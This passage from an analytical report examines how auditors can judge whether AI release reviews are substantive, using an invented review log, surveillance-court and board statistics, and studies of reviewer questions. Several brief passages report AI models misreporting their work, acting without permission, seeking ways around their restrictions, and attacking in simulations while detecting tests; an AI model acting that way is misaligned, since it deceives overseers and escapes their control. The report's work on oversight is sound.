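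Time pressure probably weakens release reviews too, especially where the evidence is difficult to assess, though the size of the effect could be very different. The patent studies measured the time the office allotted rather than how long an examiner had a file open, so they don't establish a minimum time for any particular review.

An old rule of thumb for code, repeated in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), is to review no more than 200 lines an hour. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, surveyed 75 developers in autumn 2022. The median answer for the largest acceptable change was 800 lines, which would take at least four hours to review under that rule. The survey recorded opinions and didn't test how many defects the developers would find.

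Some of the evidence that large changes lead to worse reviews is old. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a 2015 finding that the share of useful comments falls as a change affects more files, but that research covered only changes written by people. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) also found that large changes are vulnerable because reviewers' attention is spread across more material. Very small changes weren't necessarily the safest, perhaps because they gave reviewers too little context. Cutting Review 17's submission to 10,000 words would lower the implied reading speed to 111 words a minute, but it might also remove details the approver needed to spot a flaw.

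Time is also a fairly poor guide to how much code changes during a review. In four software projects, *An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request Acceptance* (2025) found correlations of 0.42 to 0.48 between a review's duration and the amount of code changed. The number of comments correlated more strongly with the amount of code changed, at 0.64 to 0.71. Duration may be a weaker guide partly because it can include long periods of waiting.

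### Summaries and faster tools

An approver might read an AI-written summary instead of the full submission. Ninety minutes is enough time to read a 5,000-word summary carefully, but the approver can then catch only flaws that the summary reveals or gives them reason to look for in the submission. An auditor would need a copy of the summary and separate access times for the summary and the submission.

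A better tool can also change how time relates to quality. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check the work of an AI agent that finds information on the web. The existing interface showed a long list of the agent's steps, with screenshots. The researchers' new interface added a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of the agent's assumptions, both with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used each interface to judge four answers, two of which were wrong.

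| | Existing interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster but made only two more correct judgements out of 48. They also became more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real gain in accuracy, and even the gain in speed is uncertain.

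The checklist may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. A summary of a release submission could have the same weakness if it repeats the developer's account of the tests without checking the results.

The type of summary may matter too. In an earlier experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements. The tasks were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two formats, but participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible description of the method could similarly reassure someone reading a summary of a safety evaluation, even if the team had made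 a mistake in carrying it out.

Longer times were associated with better checking in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but a good tool could reverse that pattern. If a developer's reviews become shorter after it introduces such a tool, an auditor can't tell from the times alone whether the approvers have become more efficient or less careful. It would be better to compare times only among reviews that used the same tool, and to treat the earlier reviews as a separate group.

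## The share of reviews that end in conditions or rejections

A short reading time suggests that an approver could easily have missed a flaw. A rejection is more direct evidence about the review, because it means at least one decision went against the launch. Of the 24 reviews in the invented log, none ended in rejection and five (21%) ended in approval with conditions. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which cases the log includes and what the conditions required.

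### Counting the outcomes

Imagine a second developer, where 40 teams each submit a model. On the first attempt the approver approves 30, rejects four and defers two, and four teams withdraw. All six teams that the approver turned back improve their work and get approval on the second attempt. So does one of the teams that withdrew, while the other three never return. The developer could truthfully report any of these figures:

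| What the developer counts | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose final decision was a rejection | 0 of 37 | 0% |
| Models that never got approval | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Rejections among all submissions, including second attempts | 4 of 47 | 8.5% |
| Rejections among first submissions | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Rejections among first submissions that ended in approval or rejection | 4 of 34 | 12% |
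| First submissions that did not get approval | 10 of 40 | 25% |

The last figure is usually the most useful because it comes closest to counting every release that the review stopped. But it leaves out approvals that required a repair before launch. It also counts withdrawals made because the company cancelled the product, so the log should record the reason for each withdrawal.

Withdrawals also affect approval rates in real data. Utah's judges approved 93% of warrant applications on first submission, or 89% if the total includes applications that officers withdrew.

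Resubmissions are easy to miscount because teams record them differently. Some teams open a new entry for each attempt. Others keep one entry open until the approver agrees, so a rejection may appear only as an old status in the entry's history. An auditor needs an identifier that connects all the attempts for one model.

Some refusals never reach the log. If an approver tells a team over lunch that the model isn't ready, the team may wait, and the model is then approved without conditions when they eventually submit it. To look for these informal refusals, an auditor can use the release calendar to list every model that had a planned launch date, then ask what happened to those that missed it. Many will have slipped for ordinary engineering reasons, but some may have been informally refused.

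### What a condition holds back

A condition due before launch can work as a temporary refusal. For example, if reviewers require a filter to be repaired and shown to block a known attack, the company can't release the model until that work is done. A limit on who may use the model holds back only part of the launch, and a condition due after launch doesn't hold back any of it.

A condition should be worded so that two people looking at the evidence would agree on whether the team has met it. They could do this for "repeat the cybersecurity tests within 60 days", but not for "continue to monitor misuse closely". The record should also show whether the team met the condition, the approver waived it, or everyone forgot about it. A waiver can be reasonable if new evidence made the condition unnecessary, so the record should include who granted it and why.

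Suppose the five conditions in the invented log were these:

| Review | Condition, due after launch | Checkable? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Report the number of misuse cases within 30 days | Yes | Met on day 28 |
| 9 | Keep improving the filter | No | Nobody can tell |
| 12 | Repeat the cybersecurity tests within 60 days | Yes | Waived on day 55, no reason given |
| 17 | Test the safeguards in languages other than English within 30 days | Yes | No further entry |
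| 21 | Monitor misuse closely | No | Nobody can tell |

The developer attached conditions to 21% of its approvals, but none of these five conditions held back a launch, and the record shows that a team met only one of them. Review 17's condition is the most worrying because, if the developer's rules required tests in other languages before release, the approver noticed a disqualifying flaw and approved the release anyway.

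Conditions due after launch can be reasonable for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. Some evidence, such as how often real users try to misuse the model, exists only once people are using it, and the developer can still restrict it then. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download. The OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that when OpenAI postponed such a model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the company could not take the weights back after releasing them. For a hosted model, the approver could strengthen a later condition by making the approval expire if the team misses the deadline.

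### The surveillance court

The best-known dispute over an approval rate concerns the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to decide whether the government may monitor suspected spies and other agents of foreign powers inside the United States. Its judges normally hear only from the government, in secret. From 1979 to 2012 they refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about 0.03%. The Justice Department's report to Congress for 2012 listed 1,789 applications involving electronic surveillance. The government withdrew one, and the judges modified 40 and denied none.

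In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, including one of the court's orders, and many critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in a letter to Senator Patrick Leahy on 29 July. He explained that the government usually sends the court a draft application about a week before it wants a decision. A court lawyer reads the draft, questions the government about it and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge may then ask for more information, hold a hearing or indicate that the application won't succeed. The government can change or abandon the application.

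The annual statistics covered only final applications, so drafts that the government dropped after hearing the judge's view appeared in neither the refusals nor the total. Drafts that it fixed counted as ordinary approvals.

Walton reported in a second letter, to Senator Charles Grassley on 11 October, that 24.4% of the matters submitted to the court between July and September 2013 had involved substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. That figure excluded corrections of typing errors. The 40 modifications in 2012 were only about 2% of that year's electronic surveillance applications. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Walton's also covered other kinds of application, but much of the gap is probably because his count included changes made from the draft stage onward.

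That count covered only one quarter, and the court was counting its own interventions while being publicly criticized. Statistics for longer periods came later, under the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which requires the Administrative Office of the US Courts to publish the court's modifications and denials separately every year.

| Year | Applications | Granted without modification | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Share not granted as proposed |
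|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,752 | 1,378 | 339 | 26 | 9 | 21% |
| 2017 | 1,614 | 1,147 | 391 | 50 | 26 | 29% |
| 2018 | 1,318 | 985 | 261 | 42 | 30 | 25% |

In 2018, the court denied 30 applications in full, nearly three times the total for the 34 years to 2012. The Administrative Office's figures also reflect what happened to drafts, so the increase doesn't show that the judges had suddenly become strict.

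These numbers are strong evidence against the claim that the government gets whatever it asks for. In about a quarter of cases, the outcome depended on how the judges and their staff assessed the application. Walton also pointed out that judges approve ordinary criminal wiretaps at an even higher rate than his court's, and few people call those judges rubber stamps.

The critics' best reply is that a modification isn't a refusal, because the government still gets to listen when a judge shortens the surveillance or requires an extra report. Like the conditions in the invented log, a reporting requirement may be useful but doesn't prevent anything. Yet it appears in the same column of the statistics as a change that removes a person or a telephone line from the order.

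The judges also depend on the government for their facts, as Walton acknowledged to the Washington Post in August 2013. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2019 that the applications contained 17 significant errors or omissions. Some of the missing facts would have weakened the case against Page. He had no representative in court who might have raised them, and the judges could not have found them by reading the applications more carefully.

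The court therefore seems to review problems visible in a draft substantively, but it is much weaker at catching facts that the applicant leaves out. The approval rate near 100% was poor evidence on either point. A release approver has the same weakness if the team that wants to launch also chooses which test results to submit. The approver is also less independent than a federal judge, who has a job for life and doesn't work for the applicant.

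### Why a strict reviewer may refuse almost nothing

Walton's letters describe repairs that the court asked for. Applicants may also repair a submission before anyone has seen it, because they expect scrutiny. Suppose a team discovers a flaw shortly before submitting. A repair would take two weeks, while a refusal would delay the launch by eight. The team saves time by making the repair first if

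*chance of a refusal × weeks lost to a refusal > weeks needed for the repair*

The expected loss is six weeks with a strict reviewer who catches 75% of flaws, so the team repairs the model. If the reviewer is lax and catches only 15%, the expected loss falls to 1.2 weeks and the team submits it without repairs.

Suppose there are 100 models, 20 of which have a disqualifying flaw, and the teams know about 16 of the flaws. To keep the example simple, assume no reviewer stops a sound model.

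| Reviewer | Catch rate | Flawed models submitted | Refusals | Flawed models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Lax | 15% | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Rubber stamp | 0% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The strict and lax reviewers each refuse three submissions, but the lax reviewer releases 17 flawed models and the strict reviewer releases one. If the teams had known about all 20 flaws, the strict reviewer, like the rubber stamp, would have refused nothing.

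Any approver with an unbroken run of approvals can argue, deservedly or not, that teams fix flaws before review to avoid a refusal. This is a good argument, but it works only if teams can find their own flaws, which is doubtful for behaviour that their tests don't cover, and know roughly what the reviewer will object to. A refusal must also be worse for them than making the repair, and they need time to make the repair before launch. They also need some reason to believe that the reviewer would refuse. Published rules or blunt comments on drafts might be enough, but if nobody can remember a refusal, new staff may wonder whether it ever happens.

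Most of this would leave traces. Earlier drafts would contain faults that the final submission doesn't, and some submissions would have been withdrawn for a recorded safety reason. The reviewer's requests for repairs would be dated before the repairs themselves. An auditor could also look for messages in which a team decides to wait because it expects a refusal.

Some of these traces are stronger evidence than others. Teams that fix their drafts without prompting may be responding to the reviewer's reputation for strictness, which even a rubber stamp can have for a while, or they may just be conscientious. A reviewer's comment identifying a serious fault in a draft is much better evidence, because it shows that the reviewer found something and that the team acted on it. The invented log starts with the final submission, so its 24 approvals could have come from either a strict reviewer or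 a rubber stamp.

### AI releases that developers stopped, delayed or restricted

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing and that the company had been aiming for an October launch. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to continue a task without permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe.

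Reporters disagreed on what to call OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, described a delay and quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) called it a cancellation but said the model might still come out later. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), OpenAI planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. The fairest entry in a release log would probably be a rejection of this version, with a link to the company's next submission.

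It is harder to establish who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly, but Beaumont, Gangwar and Jackson don't say who made it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides, but the company had been rewriting the framework since August. The safety staff may have stopped the model before anyone submitted it, the advisory group may have objected, or the chief executive may have refused. Only a refusal by the chief executive would necessarily appear in a log of release decisions. The stage is clearer, since OpenAI stopped the model after internal tests and, by Zeff's account, days or weeks before the launch.

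The decision is still some of the best public evidence that a release review at a large developer can go against a launch. It was expensive, coming the day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, and Jackson noted that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. He also addressed the suspicion that OpenAI was using the halt to advertise how powerful its models are, replying that investors had been reacting badly to such news. But his main argument was that no private company should make such decisions alone. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had reached the decision.

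Readers can learn little from one refusal about the models that OpenAI approved. Jackson reported that on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, although it often seemed to detect that the situation wasn't real.

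OpenAI's November release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the halted model, raises a similar question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points to a finding in the company's safety documentation that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The two performed similarly on most other alignment tests. Dishonest reporting was one of the reasons for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra, so OpenAI may have fixed most of the problem, or it may have accepted in November some of what it had refused in September. To tell which, an auditor would need the results of GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, and the threshold that the approver applied each time.

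Other cases from 2025 and 2026 show how many different decisions a simple count of "stopped releases" would combine:

- **OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025.** The company postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests and released it in August, so this was a deferral followed by an approval.
- **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026.** Anthropic gave this model, which could find unknown security holes in software, only to selected partners, more than 40 of them according to the website Claw Times. That is a restriction on who may use the model, in force from the first day.
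- **GPT-5.6, June and July 2026.** At the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model to customers whom the government had cleared, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported. The wider launch followed in July, Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, wrote the day before. Since the pressure came from outside, the case says little about OpenAI's own approver.
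- **An internal OpenAI model, July 2026.** The company suspended its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks after it repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions, as GMX reported. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, added that the tests before deployment had missed the behaviour. This was not a release, but it is a reminder that a review can only be as good as the tests in the submission.
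- **GPT-6 Astra, August 2026.** The delay before this release began when OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

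Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI paused some of its work that August, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. This difference alone doesn't show that OpenAI had the stricter reviewers, because OpenAI's models might have had more problems to find.

Even a rough rejection rate for OpenAI depends on how one counts. From September to November 2026, the company released at least six models: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.1 Terra, whose *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 26 October, and then GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Counting GPT-6.1 Astra as the only rejection gives a rate of one in seven, or 14%. If models that came out together count as a single launch, the rate is one in five. If the delay to GPT-6 Astra is also counted, two of the seven models were held back at some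 point, or 29%. All three figures leave out any model that OpenAI quietly told a team not to submit.

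## The number and specificity of reviewers' questions

Refusals are rare, so an auditor may have few or none to study. Questions are more common, and a good one shows what the reviewer was looking at and what worried them. The approver in Review 17 asked six questions, but an auditor can learn little from that number without reading them.

### Four tests for a specific question

A question is specific if it passes four tests:

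1. It points to an identifiable item in the submission, such as a result, a claim or a safeguard.
2. Nobody could have asked it without reading that item.
3. It calls for an answer that somebody else can check.
4. At least one possible answer would change the decision.

Suppose these were the six questions in Review 17:

| Question | 1. Item | 2. Reading | 3. Checkable | 4. Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
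| A. Are we comfortable with this? | No | No | No | Yes |
| B. How does this model feel compared with the last one? | No | No | No | No |
| C. Who ran the tests in section 5? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D. Should "jailbrake" in section 2 be "jailbreak"? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| E. The filter tests in section 6 cover only English. Is that good enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| F. Section 7 reports that the model refused 96% of requests in the password-theft test. Did that test use the release version or the earlier version listed in the appendix? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

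Question A passes the fourth test because an honest "no" ought to stop the launch, but an approver could ask it about any model without opening the file. An approver could ask Question C after reading only the table of contents, and the answer wouldn't affect the decision unless the developer's rules restrict who may run the tests. The spelling correction passes three tests but doesn't help an approver decide whether to release the model.

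Only question F passes all four. If the test used the earlier version, the developer has no refusal rate for the model it is about to release. Question E needs only a small change, to "Which of the languages in our testing rules did the filter tests leave out?" A colleague could look up the answer, and the release should stop if the rules require testing in one of the missing languages before launch.

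The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses similar criteria. Its *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021) tells staff how to question companies that want to build or change a reactor. Reviewers should refer to the relevant part of the application, explain why they can't reach a decision without the answer, and avoid requests that are open-ended or ask for anything already on file.

In the instruction's worked example, an applicant omits 11 radioactive substances from its estimate of what might be in the air where workers handle fuel. The reviewer names the substances, points out that the storage pool might release some of them, and explains that workers could receive a higher dose. The reviewer then asks only for "clarification or additional details", which is vaguer than the instruction recommends, but the explanation makes the problem clear to the applicant.

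A well-informed question can still fail the fourth test. In another example, a plant wants to check its containment building for leaks less often, using a method the regulator has already approved and found to carry very little risk. The applicant mentions that its emergency equipment reduces the risk further. A reviewer could ask by how much, but the NRC suggests this may not be worth asking, because the risk is already low enough to approve the change.

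Researchers who grade peer reviews of scientific papers tend to use scales instead of yes-or-no tests. On the five-point scale in *RbtAct* (2026), "improve experiments" gets the lowest score, and the highest goes to a comment that identifies the place in the paper, the steps or tests needed, and the result that would settle the issue. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) separates comments whose target the authors can identify precisely from those whose target they have to guess. A scale would give question E some credit for being nearly right. An auditor who uses the four tests can also give partial credit by keeping the score for each test.

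Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the research organisation METR reviewed how the company had tested whether someone could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. METR (2025) reported making 17 recommendations, including three requests for information, and classified six of the 17 as highly urgent.

Several of the reviewers' questions concerned ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had scored above the expert level on the other three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so a different score on that test might have moved a model into OpenAI's "High" risk category. Asking for more checks on ProtocolQA is much more informative than asking whether the biology results are reliable, because it concerns the result on which the decision seemed most likely to depend.

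METR also asked for clear criteria for the High category. OpenAI replied that it used "a holistic process", and later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can't be sure that a given ProtocolQA score would have changed the classification. This makes the fourth test the hardest to apply from outside. A developer can make the test easier to apply by having reviewers record which answers would delay the launch before they receive any.

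### Comments on instructions for AI agents

The best recent count of substantive comments comes from software. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to files that instruct AI coding agents, in 2,246 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many projects contain such files, with names like AGENTS.md, which tell agents which commands to run or which folders to leave alone. A mistake in one can affect everything the agent does, and no automatic test can establish whether an instruction is sensible.

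The researchers first determined whether each comment concerned the instruction file. Simple rules settled 92% of the comments, such as those attached to a line of the file. People judged the rest and agreed only moderately, at 0.630 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Two of the researchers then read about 300 changes and listed 16 concerns that a reviewer might raise, such as a missing rule, a false statement or an unsafe permission. A comment was substantive if it raised at least one of these concerns and hollow otherwise. The coders saw the changes and the comments, but not who wrote the comments or whether the reviewer was a person or an AI system. Their agreement on whether a comment was substantive or hollow was 0.918, and their average agreement on which concern a comment raised was 0.72.

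| What happened to the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody but its author effectively reviewed it | 721 | 25.1% |
| Reviewers commented only on other parts of the change | 949 | 33.1% |
| Reviewers commented on the instruction file, but every comment was hollow | 408 | 14.2% |
| The instruction file received at least one substantive comment | 792 | 27.6% |

The true share of substantive reviews is probably lower than 27.6%, because the sample included only changes with at least one comment from someone other than the author. The researchers also left out less popular projects, which may get less review.

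The second row matters most for AI releases. Sixty-nine percent of the changes also altered other files, typically four and most often code, and reviewers could discuss the code at length without mentioning the instructions. A count of comments would make these reviews look thorough. Similarly, an approver could ask a dozen specific questions about a model's benchmark scores and none about its safeguards. An auditor should therefore note which section each question concerns. Four of the questions in Review 17 refer to specific sections, namely 2, 5, 6 and 7. If the disqualifying flaw was in section 9, the questions provide no evidence that anybody looked there.

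Among comments about the instruction file, 73.9% of those by humans were substantive, compared with 57.4% of those by AI systems. Bare approvals such as "LGTM" (looks good to me) made up 18.9% of human comments. AI systems more often summarised the change without judging it, and these summaries made up 39.5% of their comments. Such a summary looks as if its author has read the file, so it could easily mislead an auditor who only checks the length of the comments.

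The coders also applied a lower standard than the four tests, because they counted pointing out a typo as substantive. Spelling, grammar and formatting accounted for 19.0% of AI comments and 2.8% of human ones. Excluding these comments would lower the substantive share to about 71% for humans and 38% for AI systems, roughly doubling the gap. Humans pointed out that something was missing in 24.6% of their comments, compared with 5.4% for AI systems. Humans also asked whether a rule should exist, which AI systems hardly ever did.

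Counting changes instead of comments reverses the comparison. The instruction file received a substantive comment in 27% of changes reviewed only by humans, 40% of those reviewed only by AI systems, and 67% of those reviewed by both. The AI systems wrote weaker comments on average but commented on the file much more often. These groups may also differ in other ways, since projects that use both kinds of reviewer might be more careful.

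Yang and colleagues also asked three AI coding agents to review 446 of the changes and compared the results with 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised. The agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns. None recognised any of the 38 cases in which a file mentioned something that had never existed. In one of these cases, an agent praised the folder structure that the human reviewer had identified as wrong.

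This comparison gave the agents no credit for valid concerns that the humans had missed, and stronger models have come out since. Still, a developer that uses an AI system to draft review questions shouldn't assume it will include the ones a person would have asked.

The method also applies to release reviews, but the percentages don't, because release reviewers are paid, the documents are much longer and somebody has to sign. Two people could score the questions from a year of release reviews without knowing who asked them, then report how often they agreed. They would probably agree less often on the fourth test than Yang's coders did on whether a comment raised any concern, because the fourth test requires knowledge of the developer's rules.

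### What counts as one review

Company boards are closer to release approvers in one respect, since senior people decide on a proposal that somebody else has prepared. Board minutes are normally secret, but *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) draws on a year of minutes from each of 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 2,459 issues from 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings between 2007 and 2009. Unusually, they record what each person said.

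The published article reports that the boards disagreed wholly or partly with the chief executive in 2.5% of decisions. Some summaries give 3.3%, which comes from the abstract of the working paper, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011). That paper's tables show that 3.3% was the share of votes that were not unanimous.

Judged by their votes, these boards look like rubber stamps. They look more active if one also counts requests for further information and initiatives, which ranged from small amendments to new policies that the board worked out itself:

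| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Decisions in which the board disagreed with the chief executive | 2.5% |
| Issues on which the board requested information, as an average of the 11 companies' rates | 8% |
| The same requests as a share of all issues | 11% |
| Issues on which the board took an initiative, as an average of the companies' rates | 8.1% |
| Issues with at least one disagreement, request or initiative | 19.2% |
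| Meetings with at least one disagreement, request or initiative | 63% |

The last two rows describe the same events. A meeting covered about six issues on average, so there were several chances for a board to do something. If a board acted on 19.2% of issues at random, it would act at least once in 72% of meetings with six issues:

*1 − (1 − 0.192)⁶ ≈ 0.72*

The actual figure is somewhat lower, perhaps because the boards' activity was concentrated in certain meetings. A company could truthfully report either that boards acted in most meetings or that they let four out of five issues pass, depending on which suited it.

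A developer can report the percentage of reviews in which approvers asked questions, or the percentage of sections they asked about. If approvers asked at least one question in each of 24 reviews, the first figure would be 100%. If each submission had ten sections and the approvers asked about two of them, the second would be 20%. The second figure is more useful because it shows how much of the material nobody asked about.

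Averages can also hide large differences. One company's board requested information on 1% of issues and another's on 21%. Boards made requests on 26% of audit issues but on none of the 191 approvals of old minutes. Leaving out such formalities would raise the overall rate from 11% to about 13%. Release logs may also contain formalities, such as approvals of minor updates, which an auditor should count separately.

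Two cases in the study also show why the wording of a question matters. At two large companies, the chief executive asked the board to approve an expensive early retirement plan, and directors at both asked about the cost. At the first, the chief executive gave a total without explaining the assumptions behind it, and the board approved the plan almost immediately. At the second, the chief executive provided detailed figures. The directors then asked which employees would qualify and which professions the company would hire to replace them, and they approved the plan only after getting answers at the next meeting.

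Each board approved its plan, so the votes would not distinguish the two. A count of requests might not either, because the researchers recorded several requests on one issue as a single request. The second review is more convincing because its board asked follow-up questions, while the first board accepted a number it had no way to check.

These were mostly government-owned companies in one country, and one researcher coded all the minutes. The study also did not measure whether the boards' questions helped them catch bad proposals. For release approvals, it is mainly useful for showing how much the results depend on what one counts, as they would for any committee.

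### When there are few questions on record

An approver may have recorded no questions because the submission was clear. This is especially plausible if the team has worked with the same approver before and knows what to explain. A large number of questions may even indicate a poor submission. The NRC wants its staff to need only one round of formal questions if possible, and encourages calls and meetings that make some of those questions unnecessary.

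But those reviewers normally produce a draft safety evaluation as well as questions. They write the draft first, leaving gaps where the application doesn't support a conclusion, and then ask about the gaps. A release approver could do the same in a page or two, noting which result supports each required finding. If the draft has no gaps, the auditor can see why the approver asked no questions. If there are neither questions nor a draft, the auditor has to take the review on trust.

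Comparing the questions different people asked about the same submission also helps. If an adviser asked five specific questions and the approver asked none, the submission wasn't clear to everyone. The approver may have read the adviser's questions and had nothing to add, in which case the log should show that the approver opened them before deciding.

Reviewers ask some questions only in conversation. METR and other outside reviewers met OpenAI's researchers to ask for clarifications before making recommendations on gpt-oss-120b, and METR's public account doesn't list what they asked. When the nuclear regulator's staff learn an important fact in a call or while inspecting documents at the applicant's offices, they can send a short written request to confirm it, which usually needs only a yes or no. A release approver could likewise post a short note after a meeting: "You told me the password-theft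 test used the release version. Please confirm."

Formal minutes are a poor source for reviewers' questions because lawyers often advise companies to leave individual questions out. Nijjar, Parker and Rosenello (2022), in *The Angel's in the Details*, recommend describing the issues and the information considered, but say minutes need not detail specific questions or name the directors who asked them. The law firm Dorsey (2005) suggests recording that members of the audit committee "asked specific questions" and that the finance chief answered in detail. An article in the National Law Review offers a similar sentence with blanks for the topics.

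Such wording may be accurate, but a company could use it after either a searching discussion or a few polite remarks, so it hardly helps to tell a substantive review from a rubber stamp. The notes that might help may no longer exist, because DLA Piper advises directors to destroy their personal notes and drafts and strongly discourages recording meetings.

In November 2018, the chair of Commonwealth Bank, Catherine Livingstone, testified to a public inquiry into Australia's banks that she had challenged management about the bank's breaches of money-laundering law at a board meeting in October 2016. A barrister for the inquiry pointed out that the minutes contained no such exchange, Malay Mail (2018) reported. Livingstone accepted this but stood by her recollection under oath. She explained that minutes don't usually record discussions word for word, according to an article in The Conversation.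 Some company secretaries interviewed for the article described themselves as a "filter" for what went into the minutes.

Murphy and Arora note in *Board papers and board minutes* that the inquiry's final report made no finding about the bank's minutes. The law firm Mallesons adds that a matter's absence from the minutes doesn't create an assumption that it never happened. An auditor should probably take the same view of a release meeting and look for other evidence, such as messages sent that day or a draft with the approver's remarks. If there is none, the auditor can't conclude that the approver was silent, but also has no reason to credit the approver with asking hard questions.

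Published accounts of AI reviews can be incomplete for similar reasons. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's report. METR had compared a draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version to describe how OpenAI responded to the request for clear risk criteria, but it removed the comparison at OpenAI's request. METR disclosed the removal and said that its conclusions had not changed. An auditor inside the company would want the original comments, with their dates and the replies, rather than either side's later summary.

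## Changes made in response to the review

An approver can ask a good question, receive a worrying answer and sign anyway. To see whether a review had any effect, an auditor can compare what the team submitted with what it released, and look for comments that explain the differences.

### Comparing the versions

The comparison needs three versions: the submission as the reviewers first received it, the submission as the approver signed it, and a description of what launched, including the filter settings and the list of customers with access. The auditor can then proceed in four steps:

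1. List the differences between the submission as received and as approved.
2. For each difference, look for an earlier comment about the same problem.
3. Check whether the team had already planned the change before the comment, for instance in its task list.
4. Compare the approved submission with the launched product.

The last step matters because a team may promise a safeguard in writing and launch without it, or change something after the approval without any reviewer seeing the change.

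Without the second and third steps, an auditor would credit reviewers for changes they didn't prompt. In the four software projects mentioned earlier, the number of comments correlated fairly strongly with the amount of code changed, but large, messy code might attract many comments and be revised many times even if its author ignored every comment. Tracing is easier in code review than in most settings because reviewers usually attach a comment to a line, and the next version shows whether that line changed. In a release submission, a comment on section 6 might lead to a new test in section 9, so the auditor also has to read the replies.

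It helps to sort the changes into four kinds:

| What changed | Invented example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The filter is robust" becomes "The filter blocked 94% of known attacks" | What readers believe about the model |
| Analysis | The team repeats a test and corrects the result | The evidence for the decision |
| Safeguards | The filter covers free accounts as well as paid ones | The protection in place at launch |
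| Release decision | The model goes to 50 testers instead of all customers, or launches two weeks later | Who can use the model, and when |

Changes of wording take the least effort and are usually the least informative, which is why the surveillance court left corrections of typing errors out of its count. But some wording changes are important. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company corrected the text three days after publication to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the full system. An approver who had relied on the original wording would have thought the safeguard better tested than it was.

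### The one changed sentence in Review 17

The log records that one sentence of Review 17's submission changed, but not which one. Here are five possibilities:

| Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "…a known jailbrake…" | "…a known jailbreak…" | Wording |
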